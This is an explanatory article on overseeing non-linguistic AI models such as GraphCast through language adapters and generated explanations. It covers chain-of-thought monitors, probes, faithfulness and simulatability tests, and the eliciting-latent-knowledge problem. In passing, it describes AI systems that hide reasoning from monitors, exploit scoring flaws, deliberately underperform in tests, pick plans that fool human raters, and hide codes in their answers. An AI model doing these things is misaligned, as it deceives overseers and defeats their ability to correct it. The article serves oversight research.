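# Overseeing AI models that do not think in words: language adapters and generated explanations

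## What language-based oversight assumes, and the models it does not fit

Overseeing an AI model means checking what it does, and where possible why, so that people can step in before a mistake or harmful action has consequences. One kind of oversight is fairly easy with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read this text, called a chain of thought, and flag problems.

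Many AI models don't write out their reasoning. A network that forecasts the weather, or merges a car's camera and radar signals, takes in numbers and puts out numbers, so any explanation of its workings in words has to come from somewhere else. Engineers have several ways of producing one, from captions to tools that turn internal numbers into sentences. The text is usually fluent, but that doesn't show that it reflects what the network computed.

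### Oversight by reading

Another program usually reads a model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes, describes a monitor as an automated system that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. This works surprisingly well because models that exploit a flaw in their scoring or follow instructions planted on a website often say so in their reasoning, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack".

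Language-based oversight works only if a model's reasoning passes through its words and those words mean what they mean to people. Korbak and colleagues argue that transformers, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, have to use their chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can by default understand that chain of thought. Either condition can fail. A model could do the incriminating part of its reasoning internally and write something harmless, or it could come to use words in a private sense that no reader can decode. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking coverage and legibility, which correspond roughly to the two conditions.

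In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years earlier the field expected agents to be black-box networks that reason in high-dimensional vector spaces and that people could judge only by their behaviour. He calls it lucky that AI turned out to be readable. That is true of language models, but black-box networks of the kind the field expected are still widely used, and some now perform their tasks very well.

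### How GraphCast takes one step

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, is a clear example of a non-linguistic model because its inputs, internal states and outputs are not text. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes the model in enough detail to follow a single forecast step from start to finish.

GraphCast works on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points covering the globe at quarter-degree spacing. Each point has 227 numbers: five surface quantities, such as sea-level pressure and the temperature two metres up, and six atmospheric ones, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 pressure levels. One state of the atmosphere therefore contains about 236 million numbers. GraphCast takes two such states as input, the present one and the one six hours earlier, along with information that can be looked up or calculated, such as the time of day, the incoming sunlight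 and a map of land and sea.

An encoder maps all this onto a coarser mesh of 40,962 nodes, spread almost evenly over the globe. Each node combines data from the grid points around it into a list of 512 numbers. Sixteen processor layers then update these lists. In each layer, every connection between two nodes computes a message from the lists at its ends, and a small neural network corrects each node's list using the sum of the messages that reach it. Some connections join neighbours and others span a large part of the globe, so information can travel from one ocean to another within a few layers. A decoder then maps the results back to the grid. It combines data from the three mesh nodes around each grid point, and a last small network turns the result into 227 numbers, which are the predicted change over six hours. Adding this change to the present state gives the next state.

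To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as input and repeats the step, a procedure known as a rollout. Forty steps produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip.

Training involves no words either. Lam and colleagues used 39 years of ERA5, a reanalysis archive, which combines past observations with a conventional weather model to estimate the state of the atmosphere at each moment. They trained GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and that archive, first over one step and later over as many as twelve. GraphCast's output does not label cyclones, so they obtained storm tracks by running a separate algorithm over the predicted pressure, wind and geopotential (a measure of how high a given pressure level lies). Uncertainty also appears in the numbers, as a blurred forecast where a human forecaster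 would write "track uncertain". The model smooths its long-range forecasts because predicting a sharp storm in the wrong place produces a large squared error.

A chain-of-thought monitor has nothing to read in a weather model, because the model's reasoning does not pass through text. A meteorologist can plot the model's outputs as maps and read them easily, but a map of Thursday's predicted pressure doesn't show why the model made that prediction.

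Other non-linguistic models share the problem. Learned physics simulators, which supplied much of GraphCast's design, predict how fluids and other materials move. Evo2 processes DNA and ESM3 processes proteins. People write both as strings of letters, but the letters stand for nucleotides and amino acids and don't form sentences. A sensor-fusion network in a car or a drone combines camera images, radar returns and laser range readings into one estimate of what is where.

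### Activations, representations and probes

Language models also compute with numbers internally. Anthropic's explainer *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how the company's language model, Claude, turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then turns numbers back into words. An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes at some layer while it processes an input. In GraphCast, the natural unit is the list of 512 numbers at one mesh node after one layer, which comes to about 21 million numbers per layer over the whole mesh.

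A representation is an activation, or a set of activations, viewed as carrying information about the input or the task. An observer can learn very little from the raw numbers one at a time. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) tried to detect tropical cyclones from single numbers in GraphCast's activations. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the storms and raises fewer false alarms. The best single number scored 0.01, which is about as good as guessing, while a weighted combination of numbers found by a second network scored 0.48. So the activations do contain information about cyclones, but it is spread across many numbers. It also changes from layer to layer. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues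 (2026) followed 205 cyclones through GraphCast. They found that in the deeper layers, the activation pattern most closely tied to a storm's position is a better match for where the storm will be in six hours than for where it is now.

An encoder is the part of a system that turns raw input into representations. In GraphCast, the encoder is one layer. Biologists use the word more loosely and call the whole protein model ESM3 the encoder when they attach it to a language model.

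The standard tool for finding out what a representation contains is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations while the network itself stays frozen. Most probes use logistic regression, p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w and b are weights the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained such probes on another weather model, Aurora, with data from two and a half days in July 2024. The probe for land against sea was right 99.89% of the time. The probe for extreme heat over Europe found 95% of the hot cases when the threshold was the 75th percentile of temperature, but only 80% at the 99th percentile. For oversight, those missed cases matter much more than the probe's accuracy, which rose from about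 96% to 99% over the same range because so few cases count as extreme at the 99th percentile that a probe that usually predicts "no" is nearly always right.

Aurora receives a map of land and sea as input, so the probe's success in separating the two shows that the encoder kept this information. Richards and Balan take the clean separation as a sign that the model relies heavily on the distinction, but a probe can only show that information is present. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activation and checking whether the forecast changes. A failed probe is also ambiguous. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) reports that Aurora's representations, averaged over space, sort mainly by season and that extreme storms do not form a group that a straight boundary could separate. The storms might be absent from the representation, or they might be present in a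 form that averaging removes or a linear probe misses.

Another difficulty is that a probe needs a label. Somebody has to decide what to look for, which is usually harder in a weather model than in a language model. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that concepts in language are already described in language, whereas physicists still argue over what counts as a coherent structure in a flow. Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, add that weather models learn from data without regard to prior physical knowledge, so they may use relationships that nobody has discovered yet. Some of what GraphCast computes may therefore have no word to describe it.

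### Catching error and catching unwanted aims

People want oversight to catch two different things, errors and unwanted aims. An error might be a forecast that puts a storm on the wrong stretch of coast, or a car's network mistaking a radar echo from a bridge for a stopped lorry. A system has an unwanted aim when it works towards something its developers did not intend, possibly while hiding it. Chain-of-thought monitoring developed mainly to catch unwanted aims. Korbak's list of things to flag includes sabotage, exploiting flaws in a task's specification, and deliberately underperforming in tests.

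The main worry with a pure predictor is error, and GraphCast has a well-documented bias toward understating how fast some tropical cyclones strengthen. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) ran it on seven such storms, including Haiyan in 2013 and Ida in 2021. The predicted central pressure followed the reanalysis closely for about the first half of a four-day window, then lagged further behind as the storm deepened. Observations would reveal the error within days, but an emergency planner needs to know before the storm lands, and an account of the model's internal state could help with that.

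Gu and Last note that the reanalysis also makes these seven storms too weak. Its lowest pressures are more than 40 hectopascals higher than the best measurements, partly because its grid is too coarse. GraphCast learned from the reanalysis, so even a perfectly accurate report of what the model represents could describe a storm that is much too weak. The overseer would need outside observations to notice.

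It is hard to see what an unwanted aim in GraphCast would be. Training compared its outputs with weather that had already happened, so no output could influence the target, and the model was never given options to choose from or rewarded for what followed. Perhaps the nearest thing is the blur in its long-range forecasts, which helps it meet its training objective but which some users don't want. A flaw in the objective explains the blur without assuming that the model has a goal. The case is less clear for forecasts of traffic or prices, where people act on the prediction and a later version of the model trains on the result.

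A model that chooses actions, such as a driving or robot controller, can find ways of scoring well that its developers never wanted if they train it on results (distance covered, collisions avoided, parcels delivered). It then makes sense to ask what the model is aiming for, which may not be clear from any single movement. An explanation has to be more reliable to reveal aims than to catch errors. A patchy explanation can help catch errors if it tends to look odd when the model is about to fail, but one meant to reveal aims has to stay reliable even where training has rewarded the model for looking good.

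### Where the words come from instead

Developers who want to use monitoring to argue that a system is safe need something to monitor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that advanced AI systems will have to keep producing readable reasoning, which might mean training another model to translate whatever they produce into text. Some form of translation is the only way to get words from a non-linguistic model. All four channels currently used for this rely on a component that learned to write from human text. That training alone enables the component to write a convincing paragraph about hurricanes, regardless of what the forecasting model computed.

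The simplest channel is text written from the model's outputs. A separate language model or a captioning head (a text-producing part usually trained on descriptions by people) turns the finished forecast into prose. If the prose also gives reasons for the forecast, it is a post-hoc explanation, and the system that wrote it may have had only the output to work from.

A language adapter passes a model's internal representations, rather than words, to a language model. In the protein experiments of *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), a trainable linear layer converts ESM3's vectors into the language model's input format and inserts them at placeholder positions in the prompt. The language model can then answer questions about the protein, but it may make little use of the vectors. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026), Fang, Fesser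 and colleagues tested six models that join biological data to a language model and found two whose accuracy depended little on the encoder's vectors, although probes could predict the right answers from those vectors.

Some models output written explanations along with their actions. For example, a vision-language-action model takes camera images and text and outputs movements, often with a line or two on why a car should brake or a robot arm should reach. The movements need not depend on this text, even though it looks like a chain of thought.

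An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, or to answer questions about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one for language models. They trained it together with a second network that has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They report that the descriptions sometimes contain verifiably false claims.

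## What it means for an explanation of a model to be faithful

A reader can catch a false description of an input by comparing the two, but an explanation of why a model produced its output is harder to check. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output.

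An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that developers attach to a model and train on explanations written by people. This training pushes the generator's text towards what a person would have written, so the text tends to be plausible, but nothing requires it to match the model's computation. A captioning head on a weather model has the same set-up. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation beside it to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge would be relying on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

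Asking people to rate explanations can't test faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, raters who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. By the same argument, a meteorologist's approval of a weather model's explanation is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

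### What a sentence about a storm can be true of

Suppose a weather model forecasts that a hurricane moving west across the Atlantic will turn north on the third day, and an attached language model generates the explanation "The storm turns north because the high-pressure ridge weakens." Storms tend to travel around the edge of a ridge, which is a long area of high pressure, so a weaker ridge can let them turn earlier. The explanation could be true of the atmosphere, of what the weather model represents, or of what caused the forecast, and each claim needs its own evidence.

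The explanation is true of the atmosphere if the ridge weakens and the storm would otherwise have kept going west. Meteorologists can investigate that with observations and physics, without looking inside the model.

The explanation is true of the model's representations if the activations carry information about the weakening ridge. A probe would probably find some, because the ridge appears directly in the geopotential data that a model like GraphCast takes as input. As *Before the Choice* (2026) points out for language models, the complete input of a deterministic model already constrains all its later activations, so reading a property from them means little without a baseline. The probe might also rely on a feature that merely correlates with the ridge, such as the season, which is a problem *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns about.

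The sentence correctly explains the forecast only if the model used the weakening ridge to predict the turn. The model might instead have learned that storms at this latitude, in this month and with this recent change of heading usually turn north, and predicted the turn from those facts alone. The ridge would still weaken, and a probe could still find information about it in the activations, but removing that information would not change the forecast.

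The storm case is hypothetical, but *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found the same pattern in a vision transformer that counts shapes. The model divides an image into patches and keeps a separate activation for each patch, plus one for the whole image. Huang and Chang ran it on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed. Then they copied a single patch's activation from one run into the other at a chosen layer and ran the remaining layers. If the answer moved towards the count in the image the activation came from, the network was using that activation.

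In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse on these patches, but swapping them could change the answer from one to two. An overseer who relied on probes would have looked in the wrong layers. Huang and Chang tested only one network, on 20 pairs of simple images, and with three or four shapes the swaps changed the count but did not reliably restore the correct total. Still, this one case shows that a model can hold readable information that it doesn't use.

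A faithful explanation, as defined here, matches what the model represented or computed while producing its output. "The model represents a weakening ridge" could therefore be faithful even when "the storm turns north because the ridge weakens" is not, since the second sentence makes a claim about causes.

An explanation can also be faithful and wrong about the weather. If the model mistakenly predicts that the ridge will weaken and turns the storm for that reason, the sentence describes the model correctly, and it is useful because a forecaster who sees the ridge holding can discount the predicted turn. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against scoring faithfulness with human-provided correct answers, since an explanation method should work on wrong predictions too. A faithful explanation of a model also doesn't establish anything about nature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*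 (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world, because the model may compute its answers differently from the process that generated its training data.

### Interventions that test an explanation

One way to test the "because" in an explanation is to change the input and see whether the output and the explanation change with it. An overseer could edit the starting state so that the ridge stays strong, or restore the ridge at every step of the rollout. If the storm still turns north, the weakening ridge was not needed for the turn. If the storm continues west instead, a faithful explanation has to change too.

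Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Walk the Talk?* using GPT-3.5, now an old language model. They asked it 100 times which of two candidates, a man and a woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time and still never mentioned gender.

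Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. They measure a concept's causal effect by how much changing the concept shifts the distribution of answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They also measure how often the explanations present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures across concepts, so it is high when explanations more often cite the concepts with larger effects. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a yes-or-no version of the same comparison as a training reward. Anyone checking a model trained this way would want a different test, because the model was trained to do well on this one.

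Weather data is harder to edit realistically than a question about nurses. Wind and pressure are closely linked, so strengthening a ridge of high pressure without adjusting the winds creates an atmosphere that never occurs. The model's response to it may reveal little about how it makes ordinary forecasts. Even a realistic edit shows only that an input matters, not how the model uses it.

Another test is to **edit the explanation** and see whether the output changes. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a version in which a language model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, and the tester checks whether the model's prediction changes. A change shows that the model follows such text when it is present, but the model may have reached its original answer another way. The test can be useful for driving models that write reasons before they act.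 It is useless for a caption written after a forecast, because replacing "ridge" with "trough" in the caption cannot change the forecast, though the caption might still describe the computation correctly.

A tester can **swap in another case's representation** either inside the model being studied or at the input to the language adapter. Huang and Chang did the first, which tests whether the representation affects the model's output. For the second, the tester leaves the forecast alone and gives the adapter activations from a day when the ridge did not weaken. If the adapter still writes that the ridge weakens, the words probably come from its language prior, meaning what a language model would say from its text training alone. If the words change, the adapter is using the representation, but the weather model may not be.

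Researchers can also remove the representation and see what happens to the output. Given a probe's unit-length direction w, they subtract the part of the activation h that lies along it: h′ = h − (w·h)w. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), earlier experiments of this kind found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters to the task. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and abstract grid puzzles through internal computation rather than written reasoning. Probes could read many of the task's variables from the network's activations, but removing the directions they found had a weak effect, or about the same effect as removing random directions.

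Removing a component can make it look less or more important than it is. Hu and colleagues note that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a missing component, which hides some of its importance. They also describe the opposite error in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops the birds' song, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers, so part of the sudden effect comes from disturbing other circuits. Even a clear effect doesn't identify what the component does. If removing the supposed ridge direction stops the hurricane from turning, that direction might encode the ridge's strength or the wind that steers the storm. Hu and colleagues recommend working out in advance what should change and what should stay the same under each account.

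Finally, a tester can **randomise the explained model** by replacing its trained weights with random numbers and generating the explanation again. If the text still gives the same reason for the turn, that reason cannot have come from what the model learned. Checks like this are worthwhile because, as Hu and colleagues warn, methods that highlight the important parts of an input can produce convincing patterns with only a weak link to the computation. If the text does change, that proves much less, because a random network still passes along some information about its input, and the adapter's words might change for reasons unrelated to how the trained model makes forecasts.

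### Predicting what the model will do

If an explanation matches how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's behaviour in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a measure on this idea. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and answer and predicts what the first model will answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

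Simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy between the two. A predictor that is already accurate has less room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

NSG is the normalised simulatability gain and A is the predictor's accuracy. A value of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it makes the predictor less accurate. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, which gives 0.0955 / 0.2750, or about 0.35. In 1,000 predictions, errors would fall from 275 to about 180.

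Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including medical records, incomes and moral dilemmas. Averaged over five predictors, NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across models, so the best explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. NSG also varied widely between tasks, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas.

Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

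Some of the gain also comes from sources other than faithful detail. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected the answer to change when it didn't. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced that to 20.4%. Any text that made a predictor expect fewer changes could produce some of this benefit.

A comparison with explanations from other models is more worrying for anyone hoping to use the measure on weather models. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, NSG fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. They found a drop in all five families and take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But most of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the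 original model's internal state. Similarly, a language model that has learned meteorology from textbooks could write the ridge sentence from the forecast map alone, and the sentence would help people predict the weather model as long as that model usually behaves like the atmosphere. A language adapter's explanations are therefore best compared with explanations written without the activations.

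Researchers also use prediction to test descriptions of a model's individual parts. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, review a method in which one language model reads a description of a neuron and predicts how strongly it will respond to each word of a text. In an early study of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score might come from the predicting model's skill at guessing patterns rather than a good description.

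### Whether the tests suit language models

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of their own answers. Most of these tests alter the input and compare outputs, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also keep its answer after the relevant words are removed, because it relies on what it remembers from training. Artificial edits can also contain patterns that the model exploits.

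Mayne and colleagues had addressed much of this earlier in the year, though not in direct reply. To measure the effect of randomness, they sampled repeated answers and calculated the score of a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, that predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with a measured 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. On a smaller set of tasks, three wordings of the prompt gave similar scores, between 26% and 30%. They also took their altered cases from real records, which avoids many of the problems with artificial ones.

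Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside in a footnote, so their objection is mainly to the older tests. They also accept that some tests can show an explanation is unfaithful, as when it attributes an answer to certain words but the answer stays the same after those words are removed. They are more doubtful of claims that an explanation has passed a test.

The weather model GraphCast has no prompt to reword and is designed to give one forecast for a given input, so its forecasts should not vary with wording or sampling. The explanation can still vary in both ways because a language model writes it, so a tester needs to try several samples and wordings before attributing a change in the text to the activations. Realistic altered inputs are also still difficult to make.

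Jacovi and Goldberg foresaw that explanations would keep failing strict tests of faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and loses information, so the two will differ for some inputs. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or groups of similar inputs. For example, knowing that a weather adapter is dependable for storms over open ocean but poor near mountains would be more useful than a single verdict on the whole system.

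### Why a faithful explanation may still fail as a monitor

Overseers ultimately want to catch problems, and a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that they will. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They developed these properties for language models, but the storm sentence shows how the four differ.

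| Property | Question | What it would mean for the storm sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see an explanation? | A forecaster receives the sentence |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the internal computation? | The model represents the weakening ridge and uses it to turn the storm |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact mechanism? | Altering a small set of activations changes the turn predictably |
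| Behavioural monitorability | Can a particular monitor detect the problem? | A forecaster using the sentence spots bad tracks better than a simple baseline does |

Li and colleagues' first case study concerns security flaws in computer code. DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, analysed 200 coding tasks, and probes on its activations could predict whether its reasoning contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability. But the researchers recorded those activations while the model reread its reasoning, so the probes may have been detecting the text it had just read. Classifiers given only the text did about as well.

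They then suppressed the direction that a probe had linked to identifying vulnerabilities. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is borderline evidence (p = 0.051) that the direction affects the answer, and it doesn't establish that the written reasoning as a whole was faithful.

The monitor in this study was a jury of three language models. It received the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its labels matched the human labels 42% of the time, whereas labeling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Two people given the same material agreed moderately well with each other. In one case the jury accepted a confident argument that hidden null characters would cause a memory overflow, although the relevant functions all stop at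 the same character, which prevents the overflow. The jury had the information it needed but judged it badly, so its failure was not evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful.

In the other case study, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B multiple-choice questions with an added claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without the claim but switched to the wrong option with it. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 correctly classified all 22 cases in a test where half were switched answers. However, the monitor had the correct answers, and a rule that used only the model's final answer did equally well. Seven attempts to find a compact cause of the switches inside the model failed. About 73% of the reasoning texts in the selected set mentioned the expert, but that doesn't show that they described the expert's influence correctly.

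Neither study cleanly separates faithfulness from monitorability, because the evidence for faithfulness is weak in one and the monitor didn't need the reasoning in the other. They do support Li and colleagues' narrower claim that evidence for one property doesn't establish the other. A stronger monitor might fix the jury's mistakes, but it could do so from the answer alone, which would leave the faithfulness of the reasoning untested.

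Li and colleagues propose that anyone making an oversight claim should list the links it depends on, from the model to the text, from the text to the output, and from both to the monitor's verdict, and label each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. A trial might show that forecasters who read the storm sentence catch more bad tracks than a baseline does. That would support using the sentence as a warning, but supporting the claim that the ridge caused the model's forecast would still require intervening on the model.

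## Reporting what the model knows versus what a person would say

The usual way to build a language channel is to train it on text that people wrote. Even if every answer matches its label in training, the channel may only repeat what a person would have said without the channel's help. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. Their example is a vault with a diamond in it, but the argument also applies to a weather model with captions.

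### The diamond and the camera

An AI system operates the vault's sensors and machinery to keep thieves out. People can watch the room through a camera, but many of the system's plans are too complicated for them to follow. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes recent footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

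Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They don't define knowledge formally, but they list signs of it. One sign is that a feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions by doing so.

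To get at this knowledge, the developers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenarios that people can label with confidence. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and puts it into words. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and gives that as the answer.

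Let T(x) be the true answer in scenario x, and H(x) the answer a person would give after watching the footage. The direct translator outputs T(x), as far as the predictor has that information, and the human simulator outputs H(x). People write the labels, so the labels are H(x), and the developers choose only scenarios that people can judge correctly, so T(x) = H(x) in every training example. Both reporters therefore give the same answers in training, and any loss that only compares answers with labels is the same for both. Held-out test questions from the same kind of scenario can't distinguish them either.

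| Scenario | Footage | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Theft behind a faked picture | Diamond | "Yes", if anyone labelled it | "No" | "Yes" |

Labelling errors favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 examples, a perfect direct translator scores 99.5% against those labels, while a perfect human simulator scores 100%.

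One way to get better labels is to have somebody stage the tampering and then label the footage, since that person knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would catch a reporter that imitates a naive viewer, but it would not catch one that imitates a thorough viewer who checks for every trick a person could devise. That reporter would fail only on tricks that depend on physics no person knows, and nobody could stage those for the training set.

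### The same problem with a weather model

GraphCast learned to predict the next state of the ERA5 archive, much as the vault's predictor learned to predict footage. The archive can be wrong about the atmosphere. Gu and Last found that it shows some intense cyclones as far weaker than they were.

Suppose a weather model represents a storm's real strength, because that affects where the storm goes and how it later appears in the archive. The model's forecast map would still show the weaker storm that the archive would record. Developers train a language adapter to produce captions from the model's activations, using captions that meteorologists wrote for thousands of such maps. A direct translator and a human simulator would write the same caption for most weather, but they would differ on this storm. The direct translator would write that the storm is stronger than its mapped pressure suggests.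 The human simulator would reconstruct the map from the activations and describe a moderate storm, as a meteorologist looking at the map might.

Captions that give reasons are a harder case than the vault example, where people can label the easy scenarios correctly. A meteorologist who writes "the storm turns north because the ridge weakens" knows why storms usually turn, but can't tell from the map why the model predicted this turn. There may be no easy cases where people know that the caption matches the model's computation. If the model relied on latitude and season, a direct translator would report that and be penalised in training for not matching the caption. The labels would then favour the human simulator from the start.

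In another respect, the weather model is easier to oversee because it doesn't choose the weather, so its adapter's mistakes should turn up only as often as the unusual storms that cause them. The vault's system searches for plans that look good to people, so it will tend to find exactly the plans that the reporter describes wrongly.

### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Since the answers don't distinguish the two reporters, most proposed remedies are based on how a reporter computes its answers. ARC tests such proposals as a game in which one player suggests a training method and the other looks for any conceivable case where it would produce a bad reporter. One good counterexample is enough to reject the method.

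An early proposal is to penalise the reporter for complexity. The penalty is meant to favour a direct translator, which only has to map the predictor's representations to human concepts, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the room. The mapping can be simple, for example if the predictor stores what is at each point in space and the reporter can find the diamond by checking the points one by one.

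Penalising complexity can fail when the predictor's representations are far from human concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the room as atoms or fields, so that even working out the number of people in it takes a long chain of definitions. The dictionary needed for translation grows with the predictor, but the size of the human simulator depends only on how people reason. At some point simulating the person becomes simpler than translating, and the penalty selects the wrong reporter. Penalising computing time has a similar problem, though they consider it more promising because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

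This gap between a model's concepts and a person's is called an ontology mismatch. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the two models of the world. Christiano and colleagues think a neat mismatch, such as atoms versus solid objects, is unlikely in practice. They worry more about messy mismatches, where a network's internal variables don't correspond to any abstraction people would recognise. GraphCast probably has both kinds. A ridge is a fairly simple pattern in its geopotential output, but the 512 numbers at each mesh node were learned in training and have no names.

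As another remedy, developers could reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state even when the footage stays the same. For example, the footage could be identical in a world where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has replaced it with a picture. The direct translator gives different answers in these two worlds, while the human simulator gives the same answer in both.

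The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which followed a contest in early 2022, give a counterexample. A reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that a program uses to make random choices. It works out which situations a person would consider compatible with the footage, then uses the seed to pick one. Its answers depend on the predictor's state but not on what that state represents. A weather adapter could likewise attribute a storm's turn to a weakening ridge on one day and an approaching trough on another, depending on irrelevant details of the activations. Swapping in another day's activations would change its text, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the adapter was interpreting them correctly.

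Several entrants tried to rule this out by requiring the reporter's answers to be useful, for example in helping a second AI reconstruct the predictor's activations. A reporter could satisfy that requirement by hiding a code in its phrasing. Even with the phrasing fixed, it could hide information in its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it had a counterexample to each main type of proposal.

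These results come from a deliberately pessimistic method. A counterexample shows only that a training method could produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues say that translating directly may be the most natural way for a network to answer. Christiano gave a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. Even a perfect score on captions is weak evidence that a weather adapter is translating, because a human simulator would get the same score.

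### How a dictionary can fit the labels and still be wrong

Ruling out human simulators wouldn't guarantee that a reporter says what the model knows. Even if developers could ensure that the reporter always follows a dictionary that links each word to some pattern in the activations, training would still have to choose the dictionary. The only test is whether the resulting sentences agree with the labels. Many wrong dictionaries could pass, because a sentence can be made true by changing what its words refer to.

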